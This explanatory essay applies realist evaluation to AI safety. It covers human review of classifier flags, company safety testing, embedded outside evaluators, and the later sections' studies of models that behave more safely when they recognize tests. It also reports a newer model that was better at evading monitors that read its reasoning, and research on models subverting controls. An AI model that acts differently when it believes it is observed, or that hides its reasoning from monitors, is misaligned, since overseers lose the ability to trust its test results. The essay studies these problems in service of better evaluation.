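Other clinics that install AI Consult may not coach their staff the way Penda Health did. Most outcome evaluations average over such differences between settings, but realist evaluators make them the main subject of study.

### Resources and responses

Pawson and Tilley hold that a program offers people resources, such as money, advice or an alert on a screen, and that its results depend on how people respond. Their response depends on their circumstances, so a program can have different effects in two places even if staff deliver it identically.

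Realists use "mechanism" to mean the resource a program provides together with people's response to it. When software warns that a dose is too high, one doctor may think "I missed that" and lower the dose. Another, who has seen the same warning for every elderly patient that morning, may close it unread. The context is whatever in the setting explains the difference, which here is the number of needless warnings. *Protocol for a realist evaluation of a COPD clinical pathway in Saskatchewan* stresses that context means more than the place where a program runs. An evaluator who describes the context as "a rural clinic" also needs to say what matters about it, for example that the nearest specialist is three hours away.

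A context–mechanism–outcome configuration is a testable statement that, in a given context, a program triggers a given response, which produces a given outcome.

A mechanism in this sense differs from a program activity. Sending an alert within a minute is an activity, and a company can do it perfectly even if every recipient ignores the alert. *The potential of programme theory in bridging the evidence into practice gap* distinguishes this realist meaning, a hidden cause that operates only in the right context, from implementation scientists' use of "mechanism" for the core function of a change process (what it aims to do). AI researchers who study the inside of a neural network use the word for a computation that produces the model's output. That kind of mechanism could explain why a classifier flagged a conversation, but not why the employee who received the flag believed it.

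*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that evaluators describe "linking mechanisms" before they choose metrics. One example is a person who uses AI to rank job candidates and takes those at the top as a shortcut. Scoring the model alone would not reveal that habit.

### How evaluators build and test a theory

*Realist evaluation for programs and services in the health area* (Quintans, Yonekura and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 texts on the method and recommended 21 stages. In essence, evaluators draft a theory, turn it into configurations, choose cases that can test them, collect data and revise.

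In *Benefits of realist evaluation for rapidly changing health service delivery*, Jagosh, Stott and colleagues (2022) describe how they did this in a British study called FRONTIER. It examined a service in which patients with muscle and joint problems see a physiotherapist at their local doctors' practice without seeing a doctor first. The team started with "if … then" statements. One was that if a practice expects physiotherapists to see each patient in 10 minutes and the physiotherapists insist on their usual 20, the doctors may come to see them as inefficient and hire other staff in future.

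Little research existed on the new service, so the team spent six months reading policy documents, blogs and magazine editorials as well. The policy documents described the service officials had planned, and physiotherapists wrote candidly in the blogs and editorials about how it was going. An evaluator of an AI safeguard could likewise compare the written procedure with what reviewers tell each other about it.

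The team then wrote rival theories that predict different responses to the same resource. Doctors might lose their skill with joint problems because the physiotherapist now sees those patients, or gain skill by learning from an expert on site. To find out when each happens, an evaluator needs to compare practices that differ in the relevant way, such as one where doctors and physiotherapists discuss cases and one where they hardly meet.

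Interviewees also have to differ from one another. Coorey, Peiris and colleagues (2020), in *A realist evaluation approach to explaining the role of context*, studied CONNECT, an Australian website that used patients' medical records to show them their risk of heart disease and help them reduce it. They chose 36 interviewees partly from login records, and got 22 frequent users, 10 occasional users and 4 who had logged in only once. In a realist interview, the researcher tells the interviewee the theory and asks whether it fits. For example, Coorey and colleagues said they had expected the heart-risk screen to make people think about steps they could take, and asked whether it had.

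In retroduction, evaluators work back from an outcome to a mechanism that could have produced it. If a patient follows a physiotherapist's advice and recovers, the evaluator may suppose that trust in the physiotherapist motivated the patient. This remains a guess until the evaluator checks something else it implies, for instance that patients with less trust follow less of the advice.

Finally, they revise their theories. During FRONTIER, the pandemic moved many appointments online. Some physiotherapists thought this saved time, while others feared misdiagnosis and doubted that patients saw it as a proper consultation. The team added both views as rival theories. It also arrived at a less obvious theory, that senior physiotherapists qualified to prescribe drugs and give injections might provide less exercise and education than junior ones, because the practice could press them to keep appointments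 short and a prescription fits into a short appointment.

### Two configurations for human review

Evaluators could use the same procedure to study human review of AI flags. At a hypothetical company, one classifier flags dangerous requests and two teams review the flags. The classifier catches 90 percent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The investigations team covers accounts that the company already distrusts, and the public team covers all other accounts.

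| Per day | Investigations team | Public team |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous conversations | 50 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9 or 10 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 8% |
| Reviewers | 5 | 10 |
| Time available per flag | 44 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

The classifier's error rates are the same for both teams. The flags differ so much in quality only because dangerous conversations are 50 times as common among the distrusted accounts. An evaluator might therefore write two configurations:

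- **Few alerts, mostly correct.** Reviewers have learned that flags are usually right, and they have time (context). A flag makes them expect danger and read the whole conversation (mechanism), so they stop most of the dangerous users (outcome).
- **Many false alarms and little time.** Reviewers have learned that flags are usually wrong, and more are always waiting (context). A flag makes them expect another false alarm and clear it after a glance (mechanism), so many dangerous users keep their access (outcome).

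Experience in hospitals makes the second configuration plausible. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes clinical alerts that fire so often that clinicians stop noticing them. In the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues, 10 of 14 trials of predictive and decision-support AI had positive results. The other four, with neutral or mixed results, tended to deliver the AI's output as an interruption that demanded a response. Four trials are too few to establish a pattern, and a fair comparison would also count the positive trials that used such alerts.

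The first configuration could be wrong, because reviewers who find that flags are nearly always right may stop reading and ban everyone the classifier flags. The investigations team would then stop every dangerous user it was alerted to, but it would also ban nine or ten innocent users a day. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* lists both alert fatigue and excessive trust among the risks that studies have reported.

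The public team should dismiss 92 percent of its flags, so a high override rate could come from careful review or from dismissing flags without review. To tell which, the company needs cases where it knows the right answer. It could plant the same conversations in both queues, some dangerous and some harmless, and count how many each team judges correctly. If the public team misses many more of the dangerous ones, the result is consistent with the two configurations. If the investigations team bans users in the harmless ones, its reviewers trust the classifier too much. If the teams do equally well, the context doesn't matter in the way the evaluator supposed.

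A poor result for the public team could still be due to either unreliable flags or limited time, since its reviewers have both. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by looking for observations that would differ depending on which one is correct.

| Observation in the public team | If reviewers have stopped believing the flags | If reviewers lack time |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases on quiet days | They still miss many | They catch most |
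| New reviewers | They start well and get worse over several weeks | They miss many from the first busy day |
| Reading time when the queue is short | It stays short | It rises |
| Interviews | "You can tell from the first line that it's nothing" | "I wanted to read on but had 60 more waiting" |

Suppose the team catches 60 of 100 planted cases on ordinary days. If it catches 90 of 100 on quiet days, the company should hire more reviewers. If it catches only 62, hiring will probably achieve little, and the company would have to improve the flags instead. That is a big job, because making half of the flags correct would mean cutting false alarms from 999 a day to 90 without losing any correct flags.

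### A medication-safety system in English general practice

*Understanding the implementation and adoption of a technological intervention* (Jeffries, Phipps and colleagues, 2017) is a realist evaluation of Eclipse Live, a system with a similar problem. Eclipse Live searches patients' records for risky prescriptions, such as a drug that a patient's kidneys can no longer handle. The researchers studied one area of southern England, where a central team of pharmacists and doctors supported the local practices and had signed them all up to the system.

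The researchers drafted configurations from earlier research and informal talks with users. They then interviewed or held focus groups with 18 people, including doctors, pharmacists, practice managers and patients, and watched one pharmacist use the system for two hours. They took early findings to later focus groups.

People seldom used the system's large set of built-in alerts. One doctor found them unwieldy because there were so many, and a central pharmacist said people lacked confidence in them because they didn't know how the algorithms worked. Practices took more notice when the central team wrote a few alerts for local projects and attached them to named patients. This is close to the contrast between the two review teams, but it also shows that people may ignore an alert because they can't tell what it is based on, which false-alarm rates would not reveal.

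Other configurations concerned ownership. The central team valued the system highly because a search that had taken three or four weeks of visits to practices now took 90 minutes. But people elsewhere saw it as the central team's tool, and some practices waited for alerts by email instead of logging in. One doctor described printed alerts in a tray with 500 other items, which could take months to work through. Jeffries and colleagues call such obstacles "blocking mechanisms". Community pharmacists, who might have used the records when they reviewed patients' medicines, had no access.

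Much of the favorable evidence came from one doctor, who reported both the 90-minute search and "virtually no negativity" about relevant alerts. That doctor also led prescribing for the central team. The doctor with the overflowing tray had no such role and rarely opened the software. An evaluator could reasonably treat this difference as a finding about context, but the favorable account also depends heavily on someone with a stake in the system.

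Jeffries and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether patients became safer, so the last part of each configuration remains a prediction. They suggest testing the configurations in other areas, such as busy city practices with high staff turnover.

### Realist studies of AI

Realist researchers have so far drafted more theories about AI than they have tested. In *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, King, Wright and colleagues (2023) looked for theories about AI in pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer and other diseases from tissue samples. They screened 1,433 records, kept 101 documents and wrote four configurations.

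Advice on using AI in pathology can differ between hospitals. In a small, nonspecialist department, a pathologist who understands the basis for an AI system's second opinion may accept it and make fewer mistakes. In a specialist center, pathologists already consult each other on difficult cases, so a second opinion from AI may do little to improve accuracy. AI could help them more by screening out negative cases to reduce their workload. A developer that tested its system only against a pathologist working alone would overestimate its value to the specialist center.

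Three of the four configurations assume that pathologists need an explanation of the AI's output before they will trust it. King and colleagues question this assumption, because current methods rarely give an informative explanation of an individual decision. They suggest that rigorous evaluation could justify trust instead, as it does for medicines whose workings doctors only partly understand. The documents also contained little about mechanisms, so the team borrowed from general theories of how people adopt technology. The team calls the configurations tentative.

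A follow-up paper, *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* (King, Williams and Treanor, 2023), reports interviews about the theories with 20 pathologists and 5 trainees. The interviewees said that evaluation and a chance to get to know the AI would build trust. They also expected needs to vary by subspecialty, and thought that whether a tool should run automatically depends on the task. These interviews improved the theories, but people's expectations of a tool can differ from how they later use it. Learning that doctors prefer tools they have had a chance to try also doesn't require a special method. The claim about small departments and specialist centers is more valuable because a study of both could refute it.

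Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, combined 21 published studies of how public bodies try to use AI responsibly and found 75 interventions, including audits, staff training and ethics boards. The same intervention often had opposite results. Training helped some staff interpret AI outputs but led others to rely on AI more and check it less. Audits improved accountability where regulation was strong and the organization had the capacity to follow up. In a fragmented organization, an audit made the system look more transparent to outsiders but didn't make anyone accountable for it.

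This is a useful warning for anyone planning to copy a safeguard from another organization. However, the contrast between audits comes from only three studies, two with good results and one without, and the organizations studied differed in many other ways.

Practitioners report the same kind of variation. According to *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, many AI tools performed well on their own but ran into difficulties in local health systems, where hospital departments differed in their data and digital equipment. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), which presents a framework called FRAME, cites realist work, but researchers who study AI in hospitals also use other approaches. For example, *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, by Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, uses NASSS, a framework that sorts the social and technical influences on whether organizations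 adopt, abandon or spread a technology. None of these studies tested a safeguard against misuse.

### Objections and replies

Realists accept that mechanisms are hard to observe, and Coorey and colleagues write that usually only a mechanism's effects are visible. Interviews help, but people don't always know why they did something, and an interviewee who has just heard the researcher's theory may agree with it out of politeness. Coorey and colleagues asked follow-up questions whenever an interviewee answered only yes or no. Evaluators can also check what people say against what they do. For example, if the log shows that a reviewer spent eight seconds on each flagged conversation, the reviewer can't have read every one, despite claiming to.

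Context and mechanism are also easy to confuse. Gagua and colleagues admit that they sometimes couldn't tell which one a passage described. Time pressure on the public team could count as context, because it comes from the staffing level, or as part of the mechanism, because a reviewer feels rushed. Jeffries and colleagues list "proactively conducting own audits" as a mechanism, although it looks more like an activity. *Applying the Behavioural Science Approach to Realist Reviews and Evaluations (BARR/E)* notes that realists define "mechanism" in different ways. Quintans and colleagues found the concepts consistent across their 19 texts, but two people who agree on a definition may still apply it differently to the same interview.

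The label may not matter much to a company that only has to decide whether to hire reviewers. It matters more when someone wants to apply the finding elsewhere, because another company can copy an activity but may not be able to reproduce the context.

Analysts may also draw different configurations from the same data. In the CONNECT study, one researcher drafted the configurations, and a second helped only to group them into broader themes. Two analysts could instead work separately on a sample of transcripts and publish how often they agreed, as Vishwarupe and colleagues' coders did for benchmarks.

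The most damaging objection is that a realist can explain any result. If a tool fails in one clinic, the evaluator can find something unusual about that clinic and call it the context. This is easy when there are few sites and many possible features. Suppose a tool worked in three clinics and failed in three others, and the evaluator looks at 30 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the tool. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, a given feature has a 1 in 32 chance (2 ÷ 2⁶) of perfectly separating the successes from the failures, and the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 61 percent.

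Realists have responded partly with reporting standards. According to Quintans and colleagues' summary, the 2016 standards require evaluators to describe the program and the theories behind it, collect data on contexts and mechanisms as well as outcomes, and report limitations and any changes to the evaluation. This helps readers follow how the evaluators reached their explanation, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is correct.

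Another reply is that realists don't claim a final answer. *How does a video feedback intervention work for people with dementia* describes the product of a realist study as a refined theory, an approximation of reality that later work can improve. This is a fair defense of a modest conclusion, as long as somebody does the later work. In the six-clinic example, the evaluator could name the feature in advance and use it to predict the results at six new clinics. If the feature were irrelevant, all six predictions would be correct by chance only once in 64 tries.

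### Subgroups and randomized trials

Trial researchers study differences through subgroup analysis, comparing a program's effect in groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age or experience. *From narratives to numbers and back* cites a peer-support program that helped participants manage their own health only if they had advantages such as a stable occupation. That result shows who benefited but not why. A steady job might bring a regular routine, money or confidence, and a program for unemployed people would need a different addition depending on which of these mattered.

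Subgroup analyses need very large samples. A trial just big enough to detect a 10-point effect overall would have to be about four times as big to detect a 10-point difference between the effects in two equal halves. Null subgroup results from a trial as small as the one by Hong and colleagues, with 153 participants, therefore don't show that everyone responded alike. Researchers who try many subgroups risk the opposite error of mistaking chance for a real difference. They can reduce this risk by using a realist theory to decide which comparison to make and predict which way the difference should go.

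Researchers disagree about whether realist evaluation belongs inside a randomized trial. Realists object that a trial balances contexts between the groups and then averages over them, although the contexts are what they want to understand. Some add that counting outcomes in two groups can never reveal a mechanism. Bonell et al. think trials can help answer the realists' own questions.

An interview from the CONNECT study shows why the control group is worth keeping. A woman in her fifties had started to check her blood pressure at the pharmacy while waiting for her medicine. She found the website's updates valuable, but she had also begun working closer to home, had more time and had decided to get healthier. Coorey and colleagues treat the new job as the context in which the website worked. The job could equally be the whole reason she started checking her blood pressure. All 36 interviewees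 came from the group with access to the website, so the interviews can't show what similar people did without it.

Frequent users were also overrepresented among the interviewees, at 61 percent compared with about 37 percent (182 of 486) of everyone with access to the website. This does no harm when looking for possible mechanisms, but a reader who took the interviews as a measure of the website's effect would overestimate it. The realist study appeared before the trial's results were available, so the researchers could not have shaped their explanation to fit them.

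A trial can also test a mechanism directly if researchers randomize the factors it depends on. The company with two review teams could randomly assign its public reviewers to three groups for two months. The first group would carry on as before, and the second would get the usual mixture of flags but three times as long to read each one. The third would get far fewer false alarms but have a smaller staff, so each reviewer would still have 4.4 minutes per flag. Only the third group should catch more planted cases if distrust is the problem, and only the second should if time is the problem.

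Ten reviewers would be too few for this trial, however many flags each read, because one unusually careful reviewer could change a group's result. Several companies would have to run the trial together. They would also need interviews at each company, since reviewers who are paid by the flag may hurry through the queue even when they have time to read.

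## Evaluating a company's safety testing as a program

Evaluators can study a company's pre-release testing of its models as a program. Its outputs are test results, reports and decisions, and its intended outcome is less harm than there would have been without the testing. A company can produce outputs without achieving that outcome, for example by publishing a long report on a new model that doesn't lead anyone to change their plans.

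### From a named risk to a working safeguard

Testing prevents harm only through a series of steps, and each should leave a record.

| Link | Record that would show it happened | Record that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company specifies a risk | A dated description of the harm, with the test result that would count as dangerous | A policy that names "biological risk" and no result |
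| It tests the right version in time | Version identifiers and dates for the tested and released models | A score next to a product name |
| Someone compares the result with the threshold | The result, its uncertainty and the threshold as it stood before the test | A statement that the model is "below the threshold" |
| A decision follows | A memo written after the result and before release, including any dissent | A launch announcement that mentions testing |
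| Engineers install a safeguard | Settings of the live product, and a test of that product | A plan to add a filter |
| The safeguard keeps working | Repeated attacks on it, incident logs and repair times | The test from launch day |

Suppose a company finishes its biological-risk tests on May 10, continues training the model until May 15 and releases it on May 20. It can truthfully say it tested before release, but it didn't test the version customers will use. Even a test of the right version can come too late, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. A test that ends the day before launch can't prevent harm during the preceding weeks of internal use.

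Whether test results affect the company's release decision is the hardest link to verify. When a model passes its tests and the company releases it, the records look the same whether the tests mattered or the company would have released it anyway. A result above the threshold provides better evidence, because responding to it requires the company to do something it would rather not do.

### What published reports let outsiders check

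*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what companies publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which exact version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were active, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. It should also describe notable disagreements about the results and the findings that would prove its conclusions wrong.

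The item about active safeguards matters because a model may refuse to answer a dangerous question that it could answer. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have reported results only for models with active safeguards, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. If a detail would help attackers, they recommend that the company leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement.

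The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet it by fully describing a poor test. Readers could at least see what was wrong with the test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is missing from public reports of AI benchmarks of all kinds. Its tool gathers scores from many sources and traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a benchmark called MATH-500.

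The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so outsiders could cross-check only the other 1.8 percent. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases.

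The 96.5 percent figure probably overstates the problem a little, since a setting missing from the tool's sources may appear in another document. But the near absence of second opinions is serious, because a reader who doubts a company's score usually has nothing to compare it with. Reuel and colleagues also leave out most decisions about process, which rarely appear in published documents. Checking whether a result changed a release requires access to information inside the company.

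### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and a workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

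The terms differ, as three of these arrangements show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, data and staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected tests | Selected models, training records and staff; the two sides dispute the scope |
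| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

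*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there is no veto at Anthropic. The conditions for Transluce come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and those for Apollo come mostly from statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). All three evaluators may tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

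Better terms have not so far produced more public evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older rules. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing. Two weeks later METR published its first embedded assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. These evaluators had seen more confidential material, so the company had more to remove. The number of redactions would therefore be a bad measure of a company's openness.

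A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Members of Parliament can read METR's terms, its conclusions and a list of what it had to leave out, but they have to trust its judgment of the evidence they can't see.

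That makes the evaluator's independence more important. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company let it use its models for free. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

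The dispute at OpenAI is about access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but Mowshowitz concludes that the November agreements fall short. Many safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

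Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluations, and use inside OpenAI, and whether their written reasoning would reveal such an attempt. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, the pilot has a fidelity problem of its own, and a finding of "no subversion" would cover only a small part of what Apollo set out to study.

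The results of a voluntary program also depend on who stays in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks of AI agents inside their companies. Participants could leave without public notice. If companies that expect a bad review leave this way, the published reviews will make the industry look safer than it is. A public list of every company that started would fix this. Medical researchers register trials before they know the results for the same reason.

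The US government has now added deadlines. In September 2026, companies pledged under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

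Companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors should apply. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without shared standards, two auditors could both approve a company's controls after checking different things. A signed contract with an auditor will show only that the company formally kept its promise to hire one.

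### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to a documented test of whether a company follows its published framework. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The February 2026 report partly covered the danger that AI might automate research and development, and drew on a survey of how staff used the company's models.

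METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for these models, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a hypothetical survey of 20 people, a single answer changes the result by five percentage points. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

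In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its own rules, since "plausible" is well short of "shown". But it does place the doubt at the third link, where someone compares a result with a threshold. Low risk doesn't excuse a missed warning, because an early-warning threshold exists to start preparations while the risk is still low. A company that notices late has lost time to prepare, even if nobody comes to harm.

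Such thresholds are hard to apply because the measurements are imprecise. In its embedded assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A company whose threshold was a doubling could not tell from that estimate whether it had crossed it. The company should decide beforehand what to do when the plausible range includes the threshold. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it makes sense for the company to act as if it has crossed it, because preparing too soon usually does less harm than preparing too late.

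### Good procedure and less harm

Both reviews assess whether Anthropic's evidence and judgments were sound, but neither estimates how much harm the company's testing prevented. That would require estimating how much harm would have occurred without the testing.

A company could produce some evidence of its safety testing's effect by writing down its release plan before the results arrive. Suppose it does this for 12 models, then delays one and adds a filter to two others after seeing the results. Testing appears to have changed three plans. The true effect could be smaller if customers' complaints would have forced the same changes, or larger if engineers built safer models because they knew a test was coming. The company would still need to find out whether the delay and the filters reduced misuse.

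If testing never changes a plan, either the models were safe or nobody was prepared to act on the results. A drill could help distinguish these explanations. With one senior executive's knowledge, evaluators could give the release committee an invented result above the threshold and see whether the committee stops the launch. This would test whether results affect decisions without waiting for a dangerous model, although a committee that suspects a drill may behave better than usual.

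### Campbell's law

Evaluators use the term "reactivity" for a change in behavior caused by measurement. In the 1970s, Campbell described a form of it now called Campbell's law. The more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. In one of Campbell's examples, a school program paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the children the answers to particular test questions. The scores went up but no longer measured what the children had learned.

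A low score on a dangerous-capability test allows a company to release its model, so staff have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Without lying, they can stop trying new prompts once the model has failed, or choose the version of a test on which it does worst. On tests of good behavior, companies want a high score, so developers may train a model on requests that resemble the benchmark until it refuses those but few other harmful requests.

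Most documented examples come from tests of general ability. For these tests, McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model to find one that fits a particular benchmark. METR may have encountered a related problem when estimating Anthropic's acceleration on a composite benchmark. Its estimate falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and one of METR's two explanations is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

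Embedded evaluators can cause reactivity too. If they judge a review team by how long each file stays open, reviewers may leave files open when they aren't reading them. Engineers may also write down fewer of their doubts once they know an outsider can read their messages, which would make the company's later records less candid.

### Models that recognize a test

McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning to the AI industry. The cars' software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and cut emissions only then. Engineers had to write that software on purpose, whereas a language model may learn to respond differently to tests without anyone intending it.

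Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, studied this in 17 models. They put 313 forbidden requests in a role-play prompt meant to get around refusals and measured how often each model responded safely. They then repeated the test with different information around the requests, for eight setups in all. Another AI model read each response's written reasoning and noted whether it mentioned being tested. The researchers checked 400 of these judgments and found 95 percent correct.

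In the table, the first figure is the percentage of safe responses, and the figure in brackets is the percentage whose reasoning mentioned a test. The last row is a simple average over all 17 models.

| Model | No cue | Told it is a test | Prompted to consider whether it is a test | Same prompt, plus records of recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3 (0) | 78 (74) | 6 (13) | 92 (97) |
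| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 (3) | 100 (94) | 62 (14) | 93 (55) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 (6) | 34 (80) | 2 (55) | 7 (92) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (0) | 10 (1) | 5 (0) | 23 (0) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) | 8 (1) |
| All 17 models | 24 (2) | 43 (26) | 28 (11) | 45 (30) |

Telling the models about the test raised the average share of safe responses from 24 to 43 percent. The change was very large in some large models and slight in small ones. The researchers deliberately left intent out of their definition of "evaluation faking", though the term sounds like an accusation. A model trained on text about students and job candidates may simply have learned that people behave better when they are being tested.

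The experiment gives strong evidence that information about a test can change a safety score, but much weaker evidence that these models detected tests by themselves. Without any cue, only 2 percent of responses on average mentioned a test, and the highest figure for any model was 12 percent.

The results for stored records may also have arisen because a series of harmful requests makes a model more cautious, whether or not it infers that someone is testing it. When Llama 3.3 could see its recent tests, its safe responses rose from 5 to 23 percent, yet its reasoning never mentioned a test. The requests may have made Mistral Large more cautious too. When it was falsely told that no evaluation was taking place, mentions of a test fell from 97 to 6 percent, but 72 percent of its responses were still safe. Alternatively, both models may have recognized the test without writing it down, which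 this method can't detect.

Fan and colleagues also conclude that models trained to reason step by step are better at recognizing tests. They base this on three pairs of models, but in the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model's recognition rose less than the other model's.

These models are old by current standards, but the problem persists. Apollo Research reports that its later work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), describes more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Evaluators who count only written mentions of a test may therefore miss more cases in newer models.

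A new version of a model can appear safer than the last one only because it recognizes more of its tests. Suppose a model responds safely to 90 percent of harmful requests when it recognizes a test and to 60 percent otherwise. If it recognizes half of its tests, it will score 75 percent. If the next version recognizes 80 percent of them and is otherwise identical, it will score 84 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60). The developer would report a gain of nine points, but the model would still respond safely to 60 percent of harmful requests from users who don't resemble testers.

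Excluding the tests that the model recognized won't necessarily correct the score. The recognized tests may be the crudest requests, which the model would have refused anyway, so the remaining ones would be harder than average. That would be the same selection bias as in a per-protocol analysis, which excludes participants who didn't follow their assigned treatment.

### Which remedies carry over

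Evaluators of human programs often use unobtrusive measures, which rely on traces people leave during ordinary activity. For example, museum staff can learn which exhibits are popular from the wear on the floor. The equivalent for AI is the log of ordinary use. Reading it afterward doesn't change the requests the model received, so it gives the model no cue that it is being evaluated. A model that expects monitoring everywhere may still behave differently from one that doesn't. Evaluators also need to protect users' privacy when they read the logs.

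The practice of using several indicators also applies to AI safety testing, provided they don't all fail in the same way. If five benchmarks all consist of blunt harmful questions, a model may detect that each one is a test, and their agreement would be weak evidence. A benchmark, a sample of real conversations and a count of banned accounts that reappear are harder to distort at the same time. Campbell's law is a reason to keep some indicators out of release decisions and to change the benchmark questions often.

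Field data are the best check on whether a model behaves in use as it did in testing. Apollo's plan to look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use would provide such data, which is one reason the dispute over the plan's scope matters. Field data can't replace tests before release, but a company can limit early use to a small group while it watches for differences from the test results.

Other remedies assume a human subject. Classroom observers may wait a few weeks until the children forget about them. A model without memory can't get used to an observer because each conversation starts afresh, and in Fan and colleagues' experiment, memory of earlier tests made recognition more common. Researchers also promise people anonymity so that they will answer honestly. This works because people fear embarrassment or punishment, and there is no good reason to assume the promise would make a model's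 answers more accurate.

Psychologists sometimes use cover stories to hide the purpose of a study, and the technique only partly carries over to AI evaluation. An evaluator can remove signs of a test or tell the model that there isn't one. For several models in the experiment, saying there was no test reduced both mentions of a test and safe responses. But real requests rarely include such a statement, so a more capable model might take it as a clue that it is being tested. Evaluators can avoid the statement by building tests from real requests, with names and private details removed.

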